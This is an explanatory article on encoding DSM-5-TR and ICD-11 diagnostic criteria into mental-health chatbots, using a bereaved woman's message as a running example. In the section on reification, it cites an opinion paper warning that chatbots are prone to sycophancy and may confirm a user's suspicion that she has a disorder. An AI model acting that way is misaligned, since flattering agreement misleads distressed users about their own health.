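# Psychiatric Diagnostic Criteria in Empathic Chatbots and the Risk of Harmful Labelling

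## What a psychiatric diagnosis is and what empathy means in a chatbot

A psychiatric diagnosis is the name of a mental disorder that a clinician applies to a person whose symptoms fit a published description. Two manuals supply most of these descriptions. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). It first appeared in 1952, and the current version, the DSM-5-TR, dates from 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. Its eleventh revision, the ICD-11, came into force in January 2022, and its chapter on mental disorders has a separate clinical manual, the *Clinical Descriptions and Diagnostic Requirements* (CDDR).

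Some developers now build diagnostic criteria into chatbots that talk with people in distress. They hope the criteria will help the chatbots miss less and ask better questions. But someone could leave a sympathetic conversation with a label for a disorder they do not have, or with an accurate label that still harms them.

Many people turn to chatbots for help with their mental health, though the exact number is unknown. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier survey estimates of roughly 25 to 50 per cent, from general-population samples in Germany and the UK and samples of chatbot users in the United States. It also cites data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which more than a million users show signs of severe mental distress. In the paper's own study of 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university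 hospital between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1 per cent) had at some time consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Among those who gave a frequency, about two thirds did so at least weekly. Of the 197 who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they regarded as a personal crisis, and two thirds of those 121 had not found it helpful.

Therapists notice the change too. A British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners found a 49 per cent rise over twelve months in patients using AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). That figure relies on what practitioners see in their own work, so it is a weaker guide than the German count. The German figures mostly reflect general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and offer little evidence about systems built around a diagnostic manual.

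Suppose a woman whose father died three weeks ago tells a chatbot that she is low most days, wakes at four, has no appetite, is exhausted and cannot concentrate. She asks, "Am I depressed?" She may well be in the everyday sense of the word, but it is much harder to say whether she is in the sense the diagnostic manuals use.

### How a set of criteria works

UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the APA's rules, which the 2022 revision left as they stood in 2013. They start from a list of nine symptoms:

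- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- too little sleep or too much
- agitation or slowing that other people can observe
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- poor concentration or indecision
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A diagnosis of a major depressive episode requires at least five symptoms that are present during the same two weeks and represent a change from how the person functioned before. At least one must be a core symptom, either depressed mood or loss of interest. Most symptoms must also occur "nearly every day", so occasional bad nights do not count as insomnia.

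The symptoms must also cause clinically significant distress or impair the person's social life, work or other important activities, and neither a substance nor another medical condition may be the direct cause. Together with the symptom count, these conditions define a major depressive *episode*. To diagnose major depressive *disorder*, a clinician must also rule out a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia, that would explain the episode better, and any past episode of mania or its milder form, hypomania, which would point towards bipolar disorder.

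Like a test in a computer program, the rule sets a threshold on a count and adds a handful of conditions that must all hold. But much of the decision depends on phrases such as "clinically significant" and "better explained", and counting can't settle whether they apply. The count also allows wide variation, since 227 different combinations of the nine symptoms satisfy the rule, and two people can both satisfy it with only one symptom in common.

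The ICD-11's criteria for depression are similar to the DSM's. Mario Maj, the psychiatrist who chaired the ICD-11 working group on mood and anxiety disorders, sets them out in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (2020). The ICD-11 adds hopelessness about the future to the DSM's symptoms, making ten, and this symptom separates depressed from non-depressed people better than about half of the DSM's items do. Both manuals require five symptoms, including a core symptom, for two weeks. The ICD-11 also requires impaired functioning, whereas the DSM accepts distress without impairment.

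Depression is an exception in the ICD-11, though, because most of the manual's entries describe the essential features of a disorder and leave the clinician to weigh them. Reed, in *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter*, defends this approach as a way of avoiding "algorithmic pseudoprecision". The manual gives symptom counts and exact durations only where good evidence supports them. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the ICD-11 describes three core elements that follow a terrible event: reliving it in the present, avoiding reminders of it and a lasting sense of threat. The DSM-5 lists twenty symptoms in four groups, which allow 636,120 combinations that qualify for the diagnosis.

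Critics have worried that looser wording would make clinicians agree less often. Reed responds with clinic studies in fourteen countries, in which two clinicians separately applied the ICD-11 requirements to the same patient. Agreement ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures are respectable, but both clinicians worked from the same clinical information. This removed one large source of disagreement, differences in what each interviewer draws out of the patient, which applies fully to chatbots.

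### The bereaved woman against the rules

Her message describes five symptoms: low mood, early waking, loss of appetite, exhaustion and poor concentration. One of them is a core symptom, and they have lasted three weeks, longer than the required two. A program that matched her words to the list would find that she met the threshold and could stop there.

| Rule | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 | Her message |
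|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Five of nine | Five of ten | Five, if each is frequent enough |
| Core symptom | Low mood or loss of interest | The same | Low mood |
| Duration | Two weeks | Two weeks; at least a month in bereavement | Three weeks since the death; no date of onset |
| Consequences | Distress or impairment | Impairment | Nothing explicit |
| Drugs, illness, past mania | Must be ruled out | Must be ruled out | Nothing |
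| Recent death | Clinical judgement | Also needs symptoms unlikely in normal grief | No such symptom |

The gaps in her account matter more than the criteria it matches. "Low most days" is weaker than the criterion of low mood for most of the day, nearly every day. She has not said whether she is getting to work, what medicines she takes, whether she has ever been manic or when this began. If she was already sleepless and miserable two months before her father died, grief is a much poorer explanation.

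The manuals treat bereavement differently. According to a note in the DSM, sadness, insomnia and poor appetite after a serious loss may resemble a depressive episode, but a true episode can also occur on top of the normal response. Clinicians must use their judgement, considering the person's history and how her culture expresses grief. A DSM diagnosis is therefore possible at three weeks, but her message does not establish one. The ICD-11 threshold is higher. Maj describes it as at least a month of depression, together with symptoms that are rare in ordinary grief: extreme beliefs of low self-worth, guilt unrelated to the person who died, psychotic symptoms, suicidal thoughts or marked physical slowing. If her symptoms began with the death, she has not had them long enough to meet this threshold.

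Maj, who sat on the DSM-5 mood disorders group, thinks the ICD-11 has this right. His evidence comes from follow-up studies, in which people whose depression came with bereavement had fewer later episodes than other depressed people, and no more than people with no history of depression. These are averages, so they support caution about the label but don't show that any particular mourner is well. A rule that waits a month will delay diagnosis for a few people who are seriously ill in the third week.

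Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for grief that does not ease, but it cannot apply to her yet. According to the review *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, the time criterion is six months in the ICD-11 and twelve in the DSM-5-TR. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* describes a WHO field study in which some clinicians still diagnosed the disorder in a written case that the researchers had meant as normal grief, less than six months after the loss.

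### A name is not a cause

If a clinician does eventually diagnose depression, the woman will know that her symptoms fit a named pattern, but not yet why she has them. Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os (2026), in *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding*, argue that the same is true of almost every diagnosis in the DSM, which establishes only that a person is in distress and meets enough criteria at a particular point in life. PTSD is one exception, because its description includes the event that set the symptoms off. The criteria for depression mention causes such as a drug or a physical illness only as reasons *not* to make the diagnosis.

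Reification is the mistake of treating a diagnostic label as a thing inside the person that causes the symptoms. "I can't sleep because I have depression" makes this mistake, since the sleeplessness is one of the symptoms on which the diagnosis was based. Unlike strep throat, which is defined by the bacterium that causes it, major depressive disorder is defined by a list of symptoms and a threshold that committees can change. The ICD-10 required at least four symptoms for a depressive episode and its successor, the ICD-11, requires five, so a person with four could lose the diagnosis between editions even if their symptoms stayed the same.

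Diagnostic names are still useful. Michael Berk and Eduard Vieta, who wrote the section on bipolar disorders in the same article as Maj, describe them as chiefly a common language, which lets clinicians find out what helps whom. For example, Reed points to several controlled trials in which grief-focused psychotherapy, which differs from the treatments for depression, helped people who fitted the description of prolonged grief disorder. Clinicians can use that description to choose a treatment that works, even though it doesn't explain why some people's grief persists.

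Veldmeijer and colleagues worry about chatbots using reified diagnostic names, meaning names treated as if they were things in themselves. Chatbots are good at simulating empathy and prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user already believes. They may therefore confirm a user's suspicion that she has a disorder, and she may come to see it as part of who she is. The paper is an opinion piece and does not measure any of this, though one of its authors, Allen Frances, led the task force that produced the DSM-IV and has seen how diagnostic categories spread after publication.

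The American Psychiatric Association is reworking the DSM. In January 2026, its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) presented five papers by the committee in charge of the manual's future. The public radio station WBHM (2026) reported that the next version will be an online "living document" with no strict timetable. Psychiatric Times (2026) reported that diagnoses will become one of four domains, alongside a person's circumstances, biological factors and features that cut across disorders, and that the planned new name is the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*. The committee has also acknowledged the problem of reification. The 2022 text remains in force for now.

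### Screening and diagnosis

A developer who wants the chatbot to answer the woman's question might use a questionnaire, usually the PHQ-9 for depression. Its nine items follow the nine DSM symptoms. The person rates how often each has bothered her over the past two weeks, from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more conventionally counts as positive. If each of the woman's five complaints troubled her on more than half the days, she would score 2 points on each, for a total of 10. None of the scored items covers a death, a medicine or a past manic episode.

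False alarms are acceptable in a screening test because it is meant to pick out people who may need a full assessment, so it has to be quick and miss few cases. If 100 out of 1,000 people have depression, a test that catches 85 per cent of them and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest will flag 85 people with depression and 135 without. About six in ten positive results will therefore be wrong. Diagnosis comes afterwards and takes longer. The clinician establishes how severe the symptoms are and what they interfere with, rules out other causes, and works out which of several disorders, if any, fits best. In the ICD-11 clinic studies, this took about an hour per patient.

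Writing on AI tends to confuse diagnostic manuals with rating scales. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions*, a survey of language models in mental health, note that models can help to score the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7, a similar questionnaire for anxiety. They also list the DSM-5 and the ICD-11 as examples of "standardized scales", although neither manual is a scale. A scale produces a score from anyone's answers, including those of a bereaved woman.

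### Empathy, and how much of it text can show

"Empathy" covers at least three things: understanding what another person feels and why, coming to feel it too, and expressing that understanding in a way the person can recognise. People can easily do one without another. For example, a doctor may understand a patient's fear but never show it.

A chatbot's text directly shows the expression of empathy. It can also give indirect evidence of understanding, at least in the practical sense of tracking what the user means. A reply that repeats the user's word "exhausted" gives very little evidence of this, but one that recognizes the worry behind her question, that her grief may have turned into something else, gives better evidence. The text cannot show whether the chatbot shares the user's feelings, because a program can print "I feel your pain" whether or not it feels anything.

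Developers have tried to build chatbots that do more than express empathy. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies of emotional-support systems, describes two influential early systems that took different approaches. Kim and colleagues aimed for perspective-taking, so their system inferred which words in a message pointed to the cause of the emotion and built its reply around them. Majumder and colleagues had their system mimic the speaker's emotion, on the theory that empathy involves reflecting what others feel. They scored the replies for fluency, relevance, apparent empathy and overlap with reference answers, all of which are properties of the wording.

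The other available measure is the user's own report. Diel and colleagues asked their patients to rate, from 0 to 100, how emotionally understood they had felt by the chatbot. Feeling understood is a large part of what people want from such a conversation, but it is poor evidence that the reply was accurate. Even ELIZA, an early program that turned keywords back into questions, comforted its users. A warm message can make the woman feel understood and still be wrong about whether she has a disorder.

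Non-directive empathy is a narrower idea, which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers made famous. The listener tries to understand people in their own terms and reflects this back, without steering or classifying them. A reply in this style might be: "It's been three weeks, and you're barely sleeping or eating. It sounds as if you're wondering whether this is still grief." Diagnostic criteria conflict with this approach because they exist to classify, and a question about early waking moves the conversation towards the manual's criteria and away from her father. But a strictly non-directive chatbot could never raise the subject of suicide unless the user did, which is a strong reason not to build one.

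### Three ways to ground a chatbot in criteria

How far the two aims conflict depends on where the criteria enter the conversation.

Diagnostic criteria can guide the chatbot's replies without appearing in them. The developer puts the criteria into the model's instructions, or has the system look up the relevant passage and add it to the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hu and colleagues describe systems that retrieve diagnostic criteria to structure the model's reasoning. The woman would see only a reply about her father and her nights, but the system would have recorded that five symptoms are possible, that the ICD-11's one-month period has not passed and that nobody has asked about suicidal thoughts. She cannot correct a judgement she never sees, and a wrong one may still affect everything the chatbot writes to her.

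The criteria can also shape the chatbot's questions. It asks when the low mood began, or whether she can still manage her work, because the answers would distinguish grief from depression. They also fill the gaps in the table above, which the chatbot cannot do by reasoning alone. However, a person who has just answered questions about sleep, appetite, energy and guilt can usually guess that the chatbot is checking for depression.

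Diagnostic criteria can also appear in the chatbot's reply as a label, such as "You have major depressive disorder." A softer version is to tell the user that her symptoms are "consistent with" depression. If she has sent only one short message, even that may be an unsupported label, meaning a reply that conveys more diagnostic certainty than the available information justifies. A chatbot can also do this without naming a disorder, for example by advising her to ask her doctor for antidepressants.

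A system may combine all three, but it can use the criteria for silent guidance and better questions without applying a label. Human services already work this way. *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders*, a page from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists among the manual's intended readers nurses, occupational therapists and social workers, who need to understand the disorders even if they never assign a diagnosis. A social worker who knew the criteria would probably ask the bereaved woman how long she had been waking at four, and whether she had thought of ending her life. The social worker could ask both questions without telling the woman that she had a disorder.

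## Turning diagnostic criteria into rules a chatbot can apply

Developers can build diagnostic criteria into a chatbot in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model, the part that generates the chatbot's text. At one end, the developer relies on whatever the model learned about the criteria in training. At the other, the model only identifies symptoms in the user's words, and a separate program counts them and applies the diagnostic rule. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on written case descriptions, as tools for clinicians. Their results therefore show how often each method finds the right diagnosis, but little about how it affects a conversation.

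### Relying on what the model knows

Language models learn a great deal about mental disorders in training, so a developer can simply describe a person and ask for a diagnosis. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance*, tried this with short descriptions of patients (vignettes) from *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book that gives the correct diagnosis for each one. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-4o, released in 2024, found 76.7 per cent of the correct diagnoses (its sensitivity), but only 40.4 per cent of the diagnoses it gave were correct (its positive predictive value).

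This kind of overdiagnosis happens because poor sleep, fatigue and trouble concentrating occur in many disorders. A description that includes them resembles many entries in the manual, and an open question lets the model name several. Given the bereaved woman's message, a model could list major depressive disorder, insomnia disorder and prolonged grief disorder, and all three could be wrong.

### Looking up the manual

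*Decoding the mind* (Cremaschi, Ditolve et al., 2025) describes LLMind Chat, a tool for clinicians that retrieves information from 719 ICD-11 entries and the matching text of the CDDR. The software converts each entry and the patient's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the description, along with the four entries whose numbers are closest to those of the description, to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

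On 104 vignettes from the same casebook, the tool's main diagnosis matched the book's in 52.4 per cent of cases. Four psychologists and psychotherapists also gave the answers an average score of 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this 76 per cent accuracy, which is too generous because the raters gave about half a point to a wrong diagnosis from the right general category. The researchers did not test Gemma 2 without retrieval, so it is unknown how much the manual helped. The choice of model clearly mattered, since a smaller Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters reached only 27.2 per cent.

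A model can have access to a manual and still use it badly, as in one LLMind Chat answer that the paper presents as correct. The patient is a 33-year-old woman with chronic suicidal thoughts, angry outbursts and a history of overdoses. The tool diagnosed borderline personality disorder and gave the code 6D10, although its own database lists the borderline pattern under 6D11.5. It cited "substance use" as evidence, but the case description mentions no drug or alcohol habit. It also counted brief manic episodes in favour of the diagnosis, although the ICD-11 does not list them as a feature of the borderline pattern.

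Retrieval also has a weakness with short messages, because a similarity search uses only what the user has written. The woman's message would probably bring up the entry on depression, but the search cannot detect that she has left out her medicines or any past mania. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, searched a database of DSM-5-TR disorders and symptoms in a similar way, so their search has the same limit.

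### Reasoning in fixed steps

A developer can also tell the model what order to use the criteria in. *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis* (Yuan, Tamo and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, evidence-guided diagnostic reasoning (EGDR). The model first extracts the patient's symptoms from a conversation with a clinician and matches them to three candidate disorders. It then checks whether the patient meets the criteria for each, checks the exclusions, and finally gives a diagnosis with its reasons.

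The researchers compared EGDR with a direct request for a diagnosis and with a general instruction to reason step by step. All three prompts included the DSM-5 criteria, so any gain came from the prompt's structure. Replacing the direct request with EGDR raised accuracy from 79 to 88 per cent for Google's Gemini, from 75 to 77 for Anthropic's Claude, and from 31 to 76 for OpenBioLLM, a medical model. For MedLlama, another medical model, EGDR did slightly worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

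Accuracy in the main test means agreement with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which produced the reference answers by applying the DSM-5 criteria to symptoms that human experts had marked in 1,339 conversations. If both models misread a criterion in the same way, their shared error would count as a correct answer. EGDR also helped in a second test that used authoritative labels, but the patients in that test had physical conditions such as asthma and pneumonia.

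Yuan and colleagues also wrote the criteria as small functions that specify the symptom count, the core symptoms and the exclusions. They used these functions to score the model's reasoning from 0, for contradicting the DSM's logic, to 3, for getting both the logic and the conclusion right. But they prompted a language model to work through the functions, so this check can go wrong in the same way the original reasoning did.

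### Expert decision trees

Sarma and colleagues left less of the decision to the model. They started from the decision trees in the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis*, a guide to working out which of several disorders, if any, best fits a set of symptoms. They turned the branches into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time. The model answered each question from the vignette, and its answers determined the next question and eventually the diagnosis.

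With the trees, gpt-4o's positive predictive value rose from 40.4 to 65.3 per cent, while its sensitivity fell from 76.7 to 70.9 per cent. At these rates, in a set of cases with 100 correct diagnoses, gpt-4o alone would find about 77 and add about 113 wrong ones. With the trees, it would find about 71 and add about 38 wrong ones. This is a good trade-off for a chatbot, because a wrong label can do harm, while someone whose diagnosis is missed can still see a doctor. The fall in sensitivity was not statistically significant for gpt-4o, though it was in four of the study's six experiments.

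The trees reduce overdiagnosis because the model never proposes a disorder. A diagnosis appears only when every answer along a branch leads to it, including the answers that rule out a drug, an illness or a competing disorder. A model answering an open question can count poor sleep and fatigue towards three diagnoses at once, whereas a tree rules out the alternatives step by step. This strictness also explains the lost sensitivity, since a single wrong "no" near the top can remove the correct diagnosis and later questions may not restore it.

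The wording of the questions also matters because models can misread clinical terms. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that the models at first confused "substance use" with the side effects of medicines. They also misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them. The researchers used some of their 93 vignettes to find such mistakes, rewrote the questions, and tested the final version on the rest.

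Both the trees and the cases come from companion books to the DSM-5-TR. The casebook uses its vignettes to teach the manual's categories, so each vignette supplies most of the facts a tree needs, which a user's first message rarely will. Karthik Sarma, the study's first author, told Dolan he would expect "much worse" performance in the real world.

*Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, 2026), a later study from the same group, used 106 vignettes from the casebook to test whether newer models still need this help. It compared standard models with reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. It also added a check in which the model reviewed its diagnoses in pairs and assessed whether one explained the other better.

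| Model | Type | Positive predictive value, alone | With the check | Sensitivity, alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard | 53% | 63% | 77% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 63% | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 57% | 64% | 75% | 73% |
| o3-pro | Reasoning | 76% | 78% | 82% | 78% |

Without the trees, o3-pro did better than gpt-4o did with them, although the two studies used different sets of vignettes. Reasoning models seem to do for themselves some of what the trees did for an older model. All four models in the table date from 2025, so current ones may do better still. When given the start of each vignette, the models produced almost no text that matched the book, which makes it less likely that they had memorised the answers.

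The instructions told the models that each patient had "one or more" diagnoses. One vignette described a person with no disorder, and every model gave that person a wrong diagnosis. The pairwise check could not have prevented this, because it compares two diagnoses at a time and stops when only one is left. One case is very little evidence about how models treat healthy people. Still, a chatbot open to the public will have many users with no disorder, so its rules must allow the answers "none" and "not enough information".

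### Knowledge graphs and logic programs

A knowledge graph stores the criteria as linked items that a program can search. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) describes one called MentalKG, which covers 23 DSM-5 disorders. Each disorder has a node that holds its mandatory symptoms, minimum symptom count and required duration. Links connect these nodes to 23 groups of symptoms and 84 individual symptoms. Another 87 nodes for differential diagnosis each hold what should prompt a comparison between two disorders, the main difference between them and the rule for choosing between them. For example, one way to tell schizoaffective disorder from major depression is to check whether psychotic symptoms have lasted at least two weeks independently of the mood symptoms.

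The researchers extracted all this by hand, and a psychiatrist checked the symptoms, the criteria and the differential rules. They built the graph to generate test cases. Language models tested on these cases struggled to separate disorders with overlapping symptoms. A chatbot could use the same graph to choose its next question. If two disorders fit what the user has said, the chatbot could look up the rule that separates them and ask about the missing fact.

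Diagnostic criteria can also be written as a logic program that computes the diagnosis. Kim and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models for Interpretable Mental Health Diagnosis*, had three language models translate the ICD-11's text on four mood disorders (bipolar I, bipolar II, single episode depressive disorder and recurrent depressive disorder) into Datalog, a language for writing logical rules. A standard engine then applied the rules to 30 invented patients, each described by a list of symptoms, the duration of each symptom in weeks, and a record of past mood episodes.

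GPT-4o wrote the best unreviewed program, which diagnosed 22 of the 30 patients correctly. GPT-4o also got 22 right when Kim and Wang asked it for the diagnoses directly. The other two models' programs did far worse than their direct diagnoses. Llama 3.2 fell from 19 correct to 9, and Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 19 to 8, though its program also gave 4 other patients the right diagnosis alongside a wrong one. After Kim and Wang corrected GPT-4o's program, it diagnosed all 30 patients correctly.

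The errors came from reading the manual too literally or too loosely:

- GPT-4o's program looked only at past episodes, because the ICD-11 asks for a "history of" certain episodes. A clinician would also count the episode the patient is having now.
- The same program defined a mixed episode as a manic episode plus a depressive one, although the ICD-11 gives mixed episodes their own requirements.
- Gemini's program made the opposite mistake and ignored the past. It also diagnosed some patients with both bipolar I and bipolar II, which exclude each other.
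- Llama's program counted symptoms without separating core symptoms from the rest and used a threshold that is not in the manual. It gave 25 of the 30 patients a diagnosis of bipolar I.

The corrections added 57 lines to GPT-4o's original 107 and removed 10. Most of the corrections required a good understanding of the manual. But anyone can read the finished program and find the rule behind a wrong answer, which is much harder when a model makes the diagnosis directly.

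The perfect score of 30 out of 30 shows only that the corrected program agreed with its authors' reading of the ICD-11. The correct answers came from the authors' own Datalog program, which they had checked by hand against the manual, and no clinician independently diagnosed the patients.

Patient 20 has had delusions, disorganised behaviour and a sense of outside control for about four weeks, and had one depressive episode in the past. The reference answer is single episode depressive disorder. That may be a fair record of the past episode, but it omits the psychotic symptoms, which are the urgent problem, because the program contains only mood disorders. When asked directly, all three language models declined to give a mood diagnosis, and the study marked them wrong.

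A narrow set of rules can produce a misleading label even when each rule is correct. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, lists nine depressive and unspecified mood diagnoses in the DSM-5-TR, including depressive disorders caused by a drug or a physical illness. A chatbot with rules only for major depression cannot identify the others and may mislabel them as major depression.

### The depression rule as a program

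The rules for a depressive episode fit into a few lines:

```
count    = symptoms present nearly every day in the same two weeks
core     = low mood or loss of interest is among them
excluded = a drug or a physical illness explains them

DSM-5-TR
  if count >= 5 of 9 and core and not excluded
     and (significant distress or impairment):
        major depressive episode

ICD-11
  if count >= 5 of 10 and core and not excluded and impairment:
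     if recent death and
        (less than a month or no symptom unlikely in grief):
           wait and ask again
     otherwise:
           depressive episode
```

If the program counts "most days" as "nearly every day", the bereaved woman has five symptoms under both manuals, including one core symptom. If it also assumes that she is significantly distressed and doing worse at work, the DSM rule returns a major depressive episode. The ICD-11 rule returns "wait and ask again", because three weeks is less than a month and she has described nothing unusual for grief.

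The DSM result depends on the unchecked assumption that no medicine or illness explains the woman's symptoms. She has not mentioned either, and a logic program normally treats a missing fact as false. This is cautious for symptoms, because a symptom that nobody has asked about does not count towards the five. For exclusions, it makes a diagnosis more likely, because the program rules out medicines as a cause when nobody has asked about them. The developer can avoid this by adding a third value, *unknown*, and a rule that prevents a diagnosis while any exclusion is unknown. For the woman, the DSM rule would then return a list of facts to ask about instead of a diagnosis.

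The DSM's handling of grief is harder to encode faithfully. A program could have applied the DSM-IV's formal criterion excluding bereavement. According to *Grief and Major Depression*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the DSM-5 replaced that criterion with a note and a footnote on how to tell grief from depression. The note, which UpToDate reprints, covers three of the woman's five symptoms but includes no instruction to subtract them from the count, so the DSM rule above leaves the note out.

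The ICD-11's wording is also less strict than the code. It rules out a depressive episode if the symptoms are consistent with normal grieving in the person's religious and cultural context. A month's duration and a symptom unlikely in grief only suggest an episode. The program turns the month into a strict cut-off, so someone could get different answers on day 29 and day 31. Kim and Wang's patient records have no field for a death. If a developer entered the woman's five symptoms in that format, at three weeks each, a program that applied the ICD-11's basic count would find a depressive episode and could not take her father's death into account.

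The DSM-5 has a better category for ordinary grief, "uncomplicated bereavement", which it lists among conditions that may need clinical attention but are not mental disorders. A program that includes this category can recognise her situation without diagnosing her with a disorder, though the chatbot would still have to decide whether to mention it.

### Why 227 combinations satisfy the rule

The DSM rule requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms. Nine symptoms can form 126 sets of five, 84 of six, 36 of seven, 9 of eight and 1 of nine, or 256 in total. The seven non-core symptoms alone form 21 sets of five, 7 of six and 1 of seven. These 29 sets contain no core symptom, so 227 sets satisfy the rule.

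Because the list has only nine symptoms, two people who each have five must share at least one, but they may share only one. One person might have low mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another might have loss of interest, guilt, poor concentration, suicidal thoughts and fatigue. Both meet the symptom rule, but they share only fatigue. The ICD-11 adds a tenth symptom, which raises the number of combinations to 545 and allows two people with five symptoms each to have none in common.

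Nine yes-or-no symptoms give 512 possible patterns, and a computer can instantly check that the rule accepts exactly the right 227. Developers can't test a prompt this completely, because users can describe the same symptoms in endless ways. All 227 patterns receive the same label, "depression". If the chatbot keeps only that label and discards the symptoms, it loses details such as whether the user can't sleep or sleeps all day, and its advice may not suit them.

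### What resists encoding

Under the DSM-5-TR's instructions, reprinted in PsychiatryOnline's *Chapter 1. Use of the Manual* (2022), clinicians should not apply the criteria "in a rigid cookbook fashion". They may diagnose someone who falls just short of the full criteria if the symptoms are persistent and severe. The threshold of five is therefore less fixed than it looks in code. A developer could let the chatbot make similar exceptions, but the chatbot would then be exercising judgement that the manual reserves for people with clinical training.

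"Clinically significant" distress or impairment is the hardest condition to encode. The manual includes it because most disorders have no biological test, and many symptoms also occur in people who are well. It calls the assessment "an inherently difficult clinical judgment", for which clinicians often need information from family members or others. A program can store the result as true or false, but someone still has to make the judgment. If the chatbot asks the woman whether her low mood is interfering with her life, she will probably say yes, as would most people three weeks after a parent's death. Her answer would meet the program's criterion but wouldn't establish whether she has a disorder.

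Even the simpler inputs depend on interpretation, because someone has to decide whether "I'm exhausted" counts as the symptom of fatigue. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, from July 2026, tested ten models on this step. The models rated transcripts of three simulated interviews on 100 items, and their ratings were compared with the consensus of an expert panel. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 72 per cent of items correct, while 108 early-career clinicians who had watched the full recordings averaged 64 per cent. On the interview about depression, GPT-5.1 scored 81 per cent and the clinicians averaged 79.

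Current models can judge symptoms about as well as junior clinicians, at least in three staged interviews. But errors add up when a rule needs several symptoms. If a model judged each of five symptoms correctly 81 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in only about 35 per cent of cases. Even a perfect logic program would then apply the rule to at least one wrong fact in most conversations, though not every mistake would change the diagnosis. More encouragingly, the models were more willing than the clinicians to mark an item "not assessable", whereas the clinicians tended to infer symptoms that were not there. A chatbot could pass such items to the logic program as *unknown*.

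### The licences of the two manuals

Copyright also affects the choice of manual. The APA owns and sells the DSM. Sarma needed the association's permission to use the casebook and could not share the resulting dataset. The copyright notice reserves all rights, including those for text and data mining and AI training. Because every prompt sent vignette text to the company that ran the model, the study used only companies whose terms barred them from training on it. A chatbot that retrieves DSM passages would likewise send DSM text to the company running its model in every conversation, so its developer would need a licence that covers this use.

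The WHO has been more open. *Scientific Update and Overview*, a review of the ICD-11, describes the WHO's approach to the CDDR as open access, and Cremaschi and colleagues could download the manual, take the ICD-11 entries from the WHO's software interface and publish their combined dataset. But free access to a manual doesn't always include permission to sell a product that contains it or to publish an altered version. Turning criteria into rules alters them, so a company still has to check the terms for adaptation as well as commercial use.

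Copyright generally protects the wording of a text more than its ideas. A developer who writes a symptom count in original code probably takes less legal risk than one who copies whole passages into a database, though a lawyer should judge where the boundary lies. Developers therefore have an incentive to paraphrase the criteria, which may reduce the legal risk but make errors of meaning more likely. Someone who knows the manual well should check every paraphrase against the original.

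## Asking about symptoms in an empathic conversation

The depression rule needs specific answers that the bereaved woman's message leaves out, so the chatbot has to ask for them. But someone who has just written about her father's death may not want ten questions in a row about her appetite and energy. If she feels interrogated, she may give shorter answers or leave.

### How patients experience structured interviews

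Some therapists worry that structured diagnostic interviews disturb their relationship with the patient. *Structured Diagnostic Interviews in Psychotherapy Training* (Palmer, Walter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 233 trainee therapists in Germany about these interviews, which follow a fixed set of questions. On average, the trainees guessed that patients would rate their satisfaction with such an interview at about 56 out of 100. Trainees who thought the interviews disturb the relationship tended to be less satisfied with them.

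Most patients don't seem to mind structured questions about their symptoms. Pettersson, Modin and colleagues (2018), in *The Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview is useful and well accepted*, questioned 125 patients at three Swedish primary care centres after a structured interview called the MINI, which covers 17 diagnoses with yes-or-no questions and took 26 minutes on average. Median satisfaction was 80 out of 100, with 93 per cent of patients feeling taken seriously and 7 per cent feeling interrogated. Some found the standard wording reassuring because it showed them that other people had the same problems. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, a study of 100 women, 3 per cent felt interrogated, even though the questions were about sex.

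So a long run of symptom questions needn't feel like an interrogation. But the Swedish patients had gone to a clinic with a problem, had agreed to an assessment and were talking to a person. Most of those who gave a longer interview afterwards thought the personal contact was important. Opinions of the yes-or-no format were mixed. Sixteen per cent of the patients admitted not telling the interviewer everything, though interviewers suspected this of only 6 per cent.

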